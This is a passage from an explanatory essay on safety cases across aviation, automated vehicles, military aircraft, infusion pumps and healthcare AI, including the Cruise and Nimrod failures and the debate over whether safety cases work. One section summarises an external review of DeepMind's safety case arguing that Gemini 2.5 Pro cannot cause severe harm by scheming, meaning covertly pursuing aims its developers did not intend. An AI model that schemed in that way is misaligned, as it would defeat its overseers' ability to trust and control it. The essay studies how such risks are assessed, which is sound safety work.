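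Aviation regulators are still adapting their rules to this problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance that calls for separate evidence on how data are chosen and how a model is trained. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with consultation continuing into 2026.

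The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA's consultation opened, so aviation entered 2026 without a settled process for machine learning like the one it has for conventional software. Aviation is also starting with models that stop learning before they enter service, which makes the certified version easier to identify.

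### Road vehicles: a defined domain and a wider argument

Carmakers began writing more safety cases after the publication of ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. Sujan and colleagues report that many early ones focused on the development process and, in extreme cases, were bulky documents that did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, but an automated car can cause a crash even when every component works as designed, for example by wrongly predicting what a pedestrian will do.

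UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers automated vehicles. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in) and its interaction with other road users. The standard gives the developer long lists of hazards to consider, and an independent assessor examines the safety case. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so the developer has to justify its own criteria. Once the vehicles are in service, the developer also has to track indicators that would show whether the assumptions behind the safety case were failing.

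Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo combines several acceptance criteria instead of relying on one crash rate, and reviews its judgement as it gains operating experience. The publication explains how Waymo builds its case but does not include all the evidence an outsider would need to check the conclusion.

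#### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over was in effect the car's minimum risk strategy, meant to reduce risk after a collision, but it caused further injury because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. A safety case therefore has to analyse the hazards of the fallback as carefully as those of normal operation. For example, the cataract agent tells a patient with chest pain to dial 999 and then ends the call, which could leave a confused patient alone if they haven't understood the instruction.

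California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the collision and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Habli and colleagues write that the suspension of Cruise's San Francisco service followed a series of pedestrian injuries. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. A regulator can use a safety case only if the operator honestly reports events that contradict it.

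#### UN and UK rules

International rules are moving towards requiring this kind of argument. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane and requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept to the approval authority. A broader UN regulation, drafted for adoption in 2026, would require a safety case for automated driving systems, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring on the road.

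Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a legal starting point for deciding how safe self-driving vehicles must be, which clinical AI lacks. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government will still have to define "careful and competent" in measurable terms. It planned to start passenger pilots in spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

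### Defence: the loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such hazards.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the failure through the three organisations involved:

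- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. At the handover, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task.
- The ministry's Nimrod project team did not read the manufacturer's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

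All three assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. There had been warnings, including a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, but the team could have seen at the time that its own list contained unresolved fire hazards.

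The Nimrod safety case took four years and, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, cost £400,000. Few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

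Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Some gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, or described an old aircraft as its designers had intended it, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked that a team had followed the process, but not whether its conclusions were right. He also warned about GSN, because a diagram that starts from the goal "the system is safe" can encourage its authors to look only for supporting evidence. Lord Cullen had already heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash.

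Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases rather than abandoning them. He wanted the services to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for front-line staff, and to call them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 to oversee safety in military flying. According to Feakins and colleagues, however, it rejected the idea of risk cases. The authority's manual for air systems, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a checklist for describing the operating context and a chapter on common pitfalls, which uses Nimrod as an example.

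A hospital could repeat the Nimrod mistake by assuming that an AI product is safe because it has regulatory clearance and many satisfied users. Hundreds of hospitals were using the original Epic sepsis model before outside researchers published results on its performance at Michigan. As a simple precaution, the first page of the safety case could list every open hazard and the name of the person who has accepted it. The hospital could also ask the independent reviewer to explain the three most serious hazards without notes.

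The US Department of Defense is exploring a similar form of argument for AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a top-level claim that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope. Developers would need approval at set points and would have to renew the evidence periodically or after significant events.

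Kapusta and colleagues also explain why separate approvals can miss a danger. Security testers might examine a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot without noticing that an attacker could manipulate its sensor data and make it move dangerously. A hospital could miss similar dangers if its IT security, information governance and clinical safety teams each review an AI product alone. The Paige software's risk of mismatching patients arose from this kind of interaction, between a privacy rule and the clinical workflow.

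### Infusion pumps: medicine's own precedent

The FDA has also tried safety cases for medical devices. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some problems came from software errors or confusing screens. In 2010 the agency proposed that manufacturers submit an assurance case with new pumps, and it confirmed the recommendation in the 2014 guidance described earlier.

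Manufacturers therefore had to connect evidence they had often presented separately. Suppose a pump's screen allows a nurse to enter 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5. The risk file might list a dose limit as the control, the software report might show that the limit works, and a usability study might show that nurses routinely override it. The manufacturer has to reconcile all three in the assurance case before claiming that the pump controls the hazard.

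The recommendation had a lasting effect on practice. Manufacturers had to learn the method, and AAMI, an American standards body for medical devices, published guidance on writing such cases. But there appears to be no published comparison of patient injuries with and without the requirement. A simple count of injuries before and after 2014 would not show whether the requirement reduced them, because older pumps stayed in use on wards after the guidance took effect.

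The infusion pump precedent shows that a medical regulator can ask for safety cases within an ordinary approval system, without a new law or agency. However, the manufacturer's safety case cannot cover how each hospital sets up its pumps, including the drug libraries that determine their dose limits.

### The sectors compared

The table compares current practice in these sectors with practice for healthcare AI under England's two standards. The aircraft entry describes certification evidence because manufacturers do not write a safety case for certification.

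| | UK nuclear sites | Airliners | Automated vehicles | UK military aircraft | Healthcare AI in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | Site licence holder | Manufacturer | Developer or manufacturer | Ministry of Defence, using evidence from industry | Manufacturer, then the deploying organisation |
| **Approver** | ONR, at important stages | Aviation authority | Vehicle approval authority, where the law requires approval | Accountable people in the ministry, overseen by the MAA | Each organisation, through its clinical safety officer |
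| **Independence** | Internal independent assessors, then ONR | Separate verification of critical software, then the authority | Independent assessor under UL 4600 | Independent review and regulatory oversight | The standards require no outside reviewer |
| **How context is bounded** | Operating rules | Certified operating limits | Operational design domain | Stated operating context and flight limits | Intended use and local assessment |
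| **Numerical target** | Benchmarks for annual risk of death | One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | None in UL 4600; human drivers are the comparison in Britain | Depends on the aircraft | None; each organisation rates its own risks |
| **Response to change** | Justification for each modification, plus periodic review | New approval for significant changes | Monitoring in service, with reassessment when assumptions fail | Updates based on service experience | Reassessment by manufacturer and deployer, with little outside checking |

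Among the sectors in the table, healthcare AI stands out for having the least outside scrutiny of the safety case and no common numerical target. But England's requirement that both the manufacturer and the deployer produce a safety case is more explicit about local use than the rules for airliners or cars.

### Practices worth borrowing

Independent review probably transfers best to healthcare AI, provided that reviewers have enough time and skill. QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser achieves nothing if the adviser does not read the work. Few hospitals could employ their own specialists in machine learning, human factors and clinical safety, but several could share a review team that examines the highest-risk products and has the authority to delay a launch.

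Hospitals could also adapt the old railway arrangement, in which the company controlling the track approved train operators' safety cases. A hospital controls access to its patient records and wards, so it is well placed to demand a supplier's safety case before connecting a product. This would work better if many hospitals made the same demand, because a large supplier can easily refuse one of them.

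Clinical safety cases often leave important assumptions in a document that nobody opens during a shift. The nuclear industry's operating rules address this weakness. Software can enforce some of these assumptions, and managers can give each of the others an owner and a regular check. The cataract clinic's threshold for nurses who miss planted omissions, described earlier, is one such operating rule.

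The practice of involving front-line staff also applies to hospitals, for the same reason as in the air force. Nurses know which alerts their colleagues ignore and what happens when a shift is understaffed. Working on the safety case takes them away from patients, so the hospital should have them describe the workflow and challenge assumptions, where their knowledge is most useful, and leave the formatting to others.

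Learning can also travel in the other direction. ONR's exercise drew on AMLAS and on lessons from the medical sector.

### Where healthcare is different

Patients vary more than roads do in the ways that matter for a safety case. Designers can't anticipate everything that happens on a road, as the Cruise collision showed, but a car's operator can often measure the limits of its domain, such as rain, darkness or a mapped boundary, and suspend the service when conditions are unsuitable. In medicine, a patient may be outside the domain because of the very disease that the system is supposed to find. A hospital also cannot turn away every patient who is outside the domain, so it has to provide another route to care, and the safety case has to cover that route.

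In healthcare, there may be no safe state to return to. A reactor can shut down, though it still needs cooling, and a car can usually stop, but a patient with sepsis gets worse while the hospital decides what to do. Switching off an AI advisory tool is safe only if clinicians can still manage without it. That depends on their skills and on staffing levels, which managers may have reduced after introducing the tool.

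Healthcare should not copy aviation's target of one in a billion. Ordinary care causes harm far more often, and such a strict limit would exclude tools that made patients safer overall. It would be more useful to start by comparing AI systems with careful, competent clinicians, and to set separate limits for especially serious errors. The comparison would have to include delays and missed diagnoses among people who cannot get an appointment, or it would make existing care look safer than it is.

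Hospitals also routinely change an AI system's alert thresholds, its connections to other software and which staff receive its results, whereas an airline cannot rearrange an aircraft's flight controls to suit its own practices. Each hospital therefore needs its own deployment safety case.

Few hospitals could spend £400,000, the cost of the Nimrod safety case, on every AI product. For 30 products, the total would be £12 million. A shared template could cover the hazards common to every site and leave each hospital to examine its own connections, staffing and fallback arrangements. This saves effort but risks repeating the Nimrod problem, in which local staff received a finished document and had no part in the thinking behind it. The template should therefore include questions that staff can answer only by watching the work.

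Unlike the nuclear industry, hospitals can also test safety by comparing outcomes between patients treated with and without an AI tool, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. For common harms, such a trial can replace a long series of assumptions about how clinicians will respond to the tool. The nuclear industry cannot randomly assign reactors to different safety systems and compare accident rates, so it has to rely heavily on analysis, component tests and layers of protection.

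Trials are less useful for rare harms. If clinicians used a tool in 20,000 visits without a fatal error, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service handling a million visits a year would see about 150 deaths annually. The safety case should therefore use trials to establish the overall benefit, and rely on nuclear-style layers of protection against errors too rare for a trial to measure.

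## Do safety cases make systems safer?

The nuclear power and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades, but this does not prove that safety cases prevent accidents. The industries also changed their equipment, training and regulators over that period, and major accidents were already rare beforehand. Supporters and critics therefore argue mostly about how writing a safety case affects the people who write it.

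### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, set out what she thinks is wrong with such arguments:

1. Someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe.
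2. People who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports this conclusion and interpret other evidence to fit. This is confirmation bias.
3. Regulators should therefore not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.
4. Engineers should look for ways the system could cause harm and design them out, because nobody can add safety at the end through certification.

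In the hypothetical cataract service, a team that wants to show its agent recognises emergencies might cite 300 test calls without a miss, while one looking for evidence that the agent is dangerous would start by examining calls in which patients hung up.

A safety case is informative only to the extent that unsafe systems fail to get one. Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe, and that developers can write a convincing case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A convincing case should then lower a regulator's estimate of the probability that a system is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.6%. If stricter reviewers passed only 20% of unsafe systems while still passing 95% of safe ones, the estimate would fall to about 2.3%.

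Leveson's evidence for her alternative has a similar gap. Her slides report that an STPA of a US missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that STPA finds hazards, but the slides do not compare accident rates with and without it.

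#### The replies

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and replies that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Leveson's criticism, however, is about how people write safety cases in practice. In a mailing-list discussion, *Measurement + Control* (2013), a University of York contributor admitted that dismissing bad safety cases as improper becomes less convincing with each new one. They also argued that designing a safe system and demonstrating its safety are complementary, and wanted to see a team use STPA and GSN together on a system that went on to be certified.

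Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that "confirmation bias" originally described a belief that grows stronger because the believer acts on it and sees the world through it. He suspects that this applies less to system safety than people have suggested. But Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. The Nimrod team's assumption that its aircraft was "safe anyway" shows that the danger is real, whatever it is called.

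The most detailed rebuttal is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* by Peter Wilkinson, who as a regulator helped develop the safety case regime for North Sea oil platforms. He objects to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support her. However, the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents.

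Wilkinson proposes countering confirmation bias with a capable regulator who challenges each safety case. He also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, which a single organisation runs under prescriptive rules. The fleet has only a few classes of vessel, while offshore platforms differ in design, equipment and ownership. Hospitals are more like the platforms in this respect. But an AI product that thousands of clinics use in the same configuration may be more like the submarines, so detailed common rules could work well for it.

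### What reviews of the evidence found

NASA funded some of the most direct work on this question. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases as well as arguments about security and other properties. In 2017 they followed this with a review of case studies and interviews with experts, which tested seven claims about the benefits. Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, summarises their verdicts:

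| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, by history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
| They improve the allocation of responsibility | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True with caveats, since the rigour can make them hard to read |
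| They help with modern certification problems | Largely well supported, especially for complex or novel systems |
| They make certification more efficient | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

The verdicts are favourable, but none includes a finding that fewer people were hurt. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also note in *Safety Cases* that the review relied only on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work. People who have spent years writing assurance cases may overestimate their value. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where much of the method originated, yet they conclude that the empirical evidence for safety cases is weak.

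A 2003 review of the British offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings support a plausible way for safety cases to reduce accidents, but they do not measure accidents.

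In a 2016 study of whether healthcare should adopt safety cases, Sujan and colleagues suggested that healthcare organisations might best use them to set out and examine their risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety. In the BIG argument paper, Habli and colleagues cite the same study for the point that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows that they work.

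The evidence for the main alternative, safety standards, is not much better. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. Aviation software has an excellent record, but the developers who follow its standards may also be unusually careful, which could explain the record. The paper's title refers to the risk that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works amounts to an experiment on the public. The experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

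It is hard to say whether safety cases work, partly because "work" can mean several things. Graydon and Holloway list ways a standard might work: it might limit the uncertainty about a system's safety, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the leverage to demand improvements. Safety cases might work in any of these ways too, and each requires different evidence. A hospital's safety case could fail to predict the rate of harm but still be worthwhile if it gave the clinical safety officer grounds to postpone a launch.

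### An outside review of one developer's case

Reviewers can at least check whether a safety case contains what engineers in other industries would expect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found several standard elements missing. The table lists these gaps and adds what each would look like in the cataract clinic's safety case.

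| Element | What the reviewers found missing | Equivalent gap for the cataract agent |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | Whether "the AI model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails | No statement of whether the claim covers the speech recogniser and fixed rules |
| Operating environment | Which staff would use the model, for what, and under what oversight | No description of who reads the summaries, or when |
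| Hazard and risk analysis | Published records of how the developer identified hazards, estimated risks and derived safety requirements | A claim of safety with no hazard log |
| Residual risk | An estimate of the risk from known weaknesses in the argument, and reasons for accepting it | A note that patients may play down symptoms, with no decision about it |
| Validity limits | A justified period of validity, and the observations that would end it | No rule for what happens when the base model changes |

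The missing definitions affect the conclusion. DeepMind stated that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. On validity, they noted that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. The clinic has a milder version of this problem, because a supplier that makes its model more talkative may also make it more likely to give advice outside the approved leaflet.

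The review covered only the published documents, and DeepMind may have kept other records internally. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms would be too harsh for a research paper. The review shows that outsiders can find important omissions with little help from the developer, but it does not show that fixing those omissions would have prevented any harm.

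This took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. A hospital with 30 AI products would need ten person-years to review them this thoroughly. That workload is another reason for the shared review team suggested earlier.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

Supporters of safety cases have responded to the charge of confirmation bias by adding defeaters to the method. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The team records each one next to the part of the argument it affects, investigates it, and either resolves it or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

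The retrained AI Clinician for sepsis provides a claim to test. Its training discouraged the maximum dose of vasopressor for patients with high blood pressure but did not rule it out, so a hospital might add a software check that blocks the recommendation whenever mean arterial pressure is above 95 mm Hg. An invented safety case could then deal with a defeater as follows:

1. **Claim:** the system will never recommend the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is high.
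2. **Evidence:** the team ran the check on 10,000 past records with pressures above 95, and it blocked every such recommendation.
3. **Defeater:** the recorded pressure may be wrong. Intensive care units often measure pressure through a tube in an artery, connected to a sensor that staff must keep level with the heart. A sensor 30 centimetres too high reads about 22 mm Hg too low, so a true pressure of 100 appears as 78 and the check does nothing.
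4. **Investigation:** the team compares 500 arterial readings with readings from an arm cuff taken at the same time. In ten pairs, the arterial reading is at least 20 mm Hg lower.
5. **Response:** the software withholds any recommendation for a high vasopressor dose until a nurse has confirmed the sensor's position. The team also rewrites the claim to say that the protection depends on this confirmation.

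The evidence is still correct despite the defeater, since the check did block all 10,000 cases. The mistake is to infer the patient's condition from the record. More tests on stored records would not have revealed this mistake, because those records contain the same wrong pressures.

The response creates new doubts, because a nurse may confirm the position without looking, or the extra step may delay treatment for a patient whose pressure really is low. The team also has to interpret the ten discrepancies, since cuff readings can be wrong too. The team has to decide when to stop pursuing doubts, and the safety case should record who accepted the ones that remain.

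A team using STPA could have found the same defeater. Leveson explains in her slides that accidents happen when a controller's model of a process differs from the actual process, and a badly placed sensor causes that mismatch. A team could therefore use STPA to search for defeaters and GSN to record what it did about them.

#### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have made this search for doubts central to a method called Assurance 2.0. It examines how strongly the evidence and argument support a safety case's claim, what defeaters the team has found, and which doubts remain. It aims for "indefeasible" justification, which Rushby (2017) defines as being so sure we have considered every contingency that no new evidence we can imagine would change our belief.

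He gives the example of Alice, who reads the time from a clock without considering that it may be faulty. If the clock has stopped but happens to show the right time, her belief is true but poorly justified. A hospital would be in the same position if its AI tool had caused no harm only because no difficult case had come up yet.

This standard is limited by what the team can imagine. A team that has never thought about the sensor's position could sincerely regard its case as indefeasible. Outside reviewers help because they think of different things, especially if they do their own analysis before reading the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order. They used Assurance 2.0 for their review and found it effective, but Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and the project did not compare the method with an ordinary expert review.

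#### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually supported them with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a historical study. According to Rushby, the study examined 12 proposals and found that all could produce implausible results.

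Such calculations are difficult partly because claims can depend on each other. If a safety case needs 20 claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each, confidence in the whole case could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related.

Barrett and colleagues tried a more modest approach, asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The two reviewers who did this said it made them look at the evidence from different angles but that the outputs were not directly useful. They reported their judgements in words such as "weak" and "moderate". A hospital could do the same and also name the weakest part of its argument, so that reviewers know where to start.

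### Language models as assistants

Language models can now suggest defeaters and draft safety documents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Fourteen concerned assurance cases and defeaters, and nine of those relied mainly on prompting, without retrieving the project's own documents or training the model for the task.

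The review found that models can quickly produce useful suggestions, but that they tended to miss rare hazards, repeat themselves, make unstated assumptions and propose weak controls. Some of the papers tested models that are now two or three years old, so current models may do much better. Better models would still lack information held only in a manufacturer's private files, unless someone gave them access. For example, a model asked to criticise the sepsis case might mention that arterial sensors can be out of position but miss that one ward's bed frames make this common.

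Published tests may also make the models look better than they are. Many use well-known public examples, which a model may have seen in training along with the experts' answers. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing on private or newly written cases, comparing the output with an expert analysis, and measuring unsupported claims, duplicates and review time as well as coverage.

A single accuracy figure could be misleading here. Suppose experts have identified 20 serious defeaters in a safety case, and a model lists 60, of which 14 match the experts' list. The model has found 70% of the known defeaters, but only 23% of its suggestions match one. Checking all 60 at ten minutes each would take ten hours. That might be worthwhile if one of the other 46 turned out to be a serious problem the experts had missed, but not if they were all generic.

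Using a model to write an argument is riskier than using it to criticise one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think harder about their system, which might not happen if software did the writing. Automation could also make it easier to produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic document that merely confirms a decision. If a model can write a convincing case for an unsafe system as easily as for a safe one, reviewers will have even less reason to trust a well-written case.

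The clinic's staff could sensibly write the main argument themselves, use a model to suggest objections, and have a qualified person decide on each objection and record why. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose something similar for medical devices. In their framework, every suggestion links to its source and is provisional until an expert reviews it. They have outlined how to evaluate the framework but have not yet shown that it improves safety analysis.

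### Trials and standards as alternatives

Clinical trials and conformity to standards answer different questions from a safety case:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Whether patients did better on average with the tool than without it | Rare harms, later software versions, and sites unlike those in the trial |
| Conformity to a standard | That the developer completed a set of activities that experts consider important | Whether those activities were enough for this system in this hospital |
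| Safety case | Why accountable people believe that they have controlled each known hazard, and under what conditions | Whether patients actually suffer less harm as a result |

A trial can show that a safety case is wrong, for example if the case treats nurses as a reliable control but patients in the trial do worse. A safety case can also reveal the limits of a trial. For example, a trial of the cataract agent might have had a research nurse on duty for every call, which most clinics could not arrange.

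Standards let an inspector check conformity quickly and compare products. Winstead considers prescriptive standards adequate for established technology with a simple, predictable design and limited consequences if it fails. He favours assurance cases for systems that are novel, complex or critical. By this test, an appointment-reminder system probably needs only a checklist, while an agent that decides whether a patient sees a nurse needs a full assurance case.

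Graydon and Holloway point out another limit: many software standards are mainly about correctness. They help show that software meets its specification, but the specification itself may be unsafe. For example, a speech recogniser could meet every accuracy requirement, yet the clinic's decision to replace a nurse's call with an automated one could do more harm than any transcription error. A safety case covers that decision if its top claim is about the whole service.

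A high-risk tool therefore warrants all three, with the safety case explaining how the other evidence applies to the conditions in a particular hospital. But this is the most expensive option, and it makes sense only if the safety case adds enough to justify its cost.

### How a study could settle the question

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same effort, rather than tested for whether they have any effect, because they use money and staff time that could go to other safety work. Their example, from aviation software, compares a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. They would first measure whether engineers understood and controlled hazards better, then count safety events caused by software over five years.

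A similar study in healthcare could randomly assign hospitals that are about to install the same AI tool to one of three groups, each with the same budget of staff hours:

- The first group completes a hazard log and a standard checklist.
- The second uses the extra hours to search for hazards and fix them, as Leveson recommends, without writing an argument.
- The third writes a safety case with explicit defeaters, which an independent reviewer can reject.

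Random assignment matters because hospitals that choose to write good safety cases may be more careful in other ways. To compare the groups, the researchers could ask clinicians to examine a random sample of patient records without telling them which group each hospital is in. They should not rely on incident reports, since staff who have worked on a safety case may report more problems even if fewer occur.

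The main obstacle is the rarity of serious harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many records:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If an AI tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and a safety case halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 records in each group to detect the difference. In practice it would need more, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

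A more realistic trial would count dangerous errors that get past every control, whether or not they harm the patient. If 2% of records contained such an error and a safety case halved that rate, each group would need about 2,300 records. Allowing for similarity between records from the same hospital might double this to 4,600, or 100 records from each of 46 hospitals. The whole study would involve 138 hospitals and 13,800 records, which would take reviewers about 2,300 hours at ten minutes each. This is a large trial, but possible for a widely used tool.

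The results could also show why safety cases work, if they do. If the second and third groups did equally well, and better than the first, the benefit would come from the search for hazards, and the written argument would add little. If the third group did best, but only in hospitals where the reviewer had sent the case back, the benefit would probably come from independent review. The researchers could check this by recording every change that hospitals made to the tool or the workflow before launch, and what prompted it.

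One trial would not show whether safety cases make every kind of system safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar aircraft braking system but reduce safety events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. The healthcare study should include both a simple tool and a more autonomous one. It would be easier to run in a country that does not already expect hospitals to write safety cases. In England, the researchers could have every hospital meet the existing minimum requirement for safety cases and randomly assign only the search for defeaters and the independent review.

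Habli, Alexander and Hawkins doubt that industry would pay for such a large comparison and expect observational case studies to be more practical. A few hospitals could start by letting researchers watch them write safety cases for real products and follow each product for a year. If writing the safety cases never changed a design, a staffing plan or a launch date, it would be hard to see how it protected patients.
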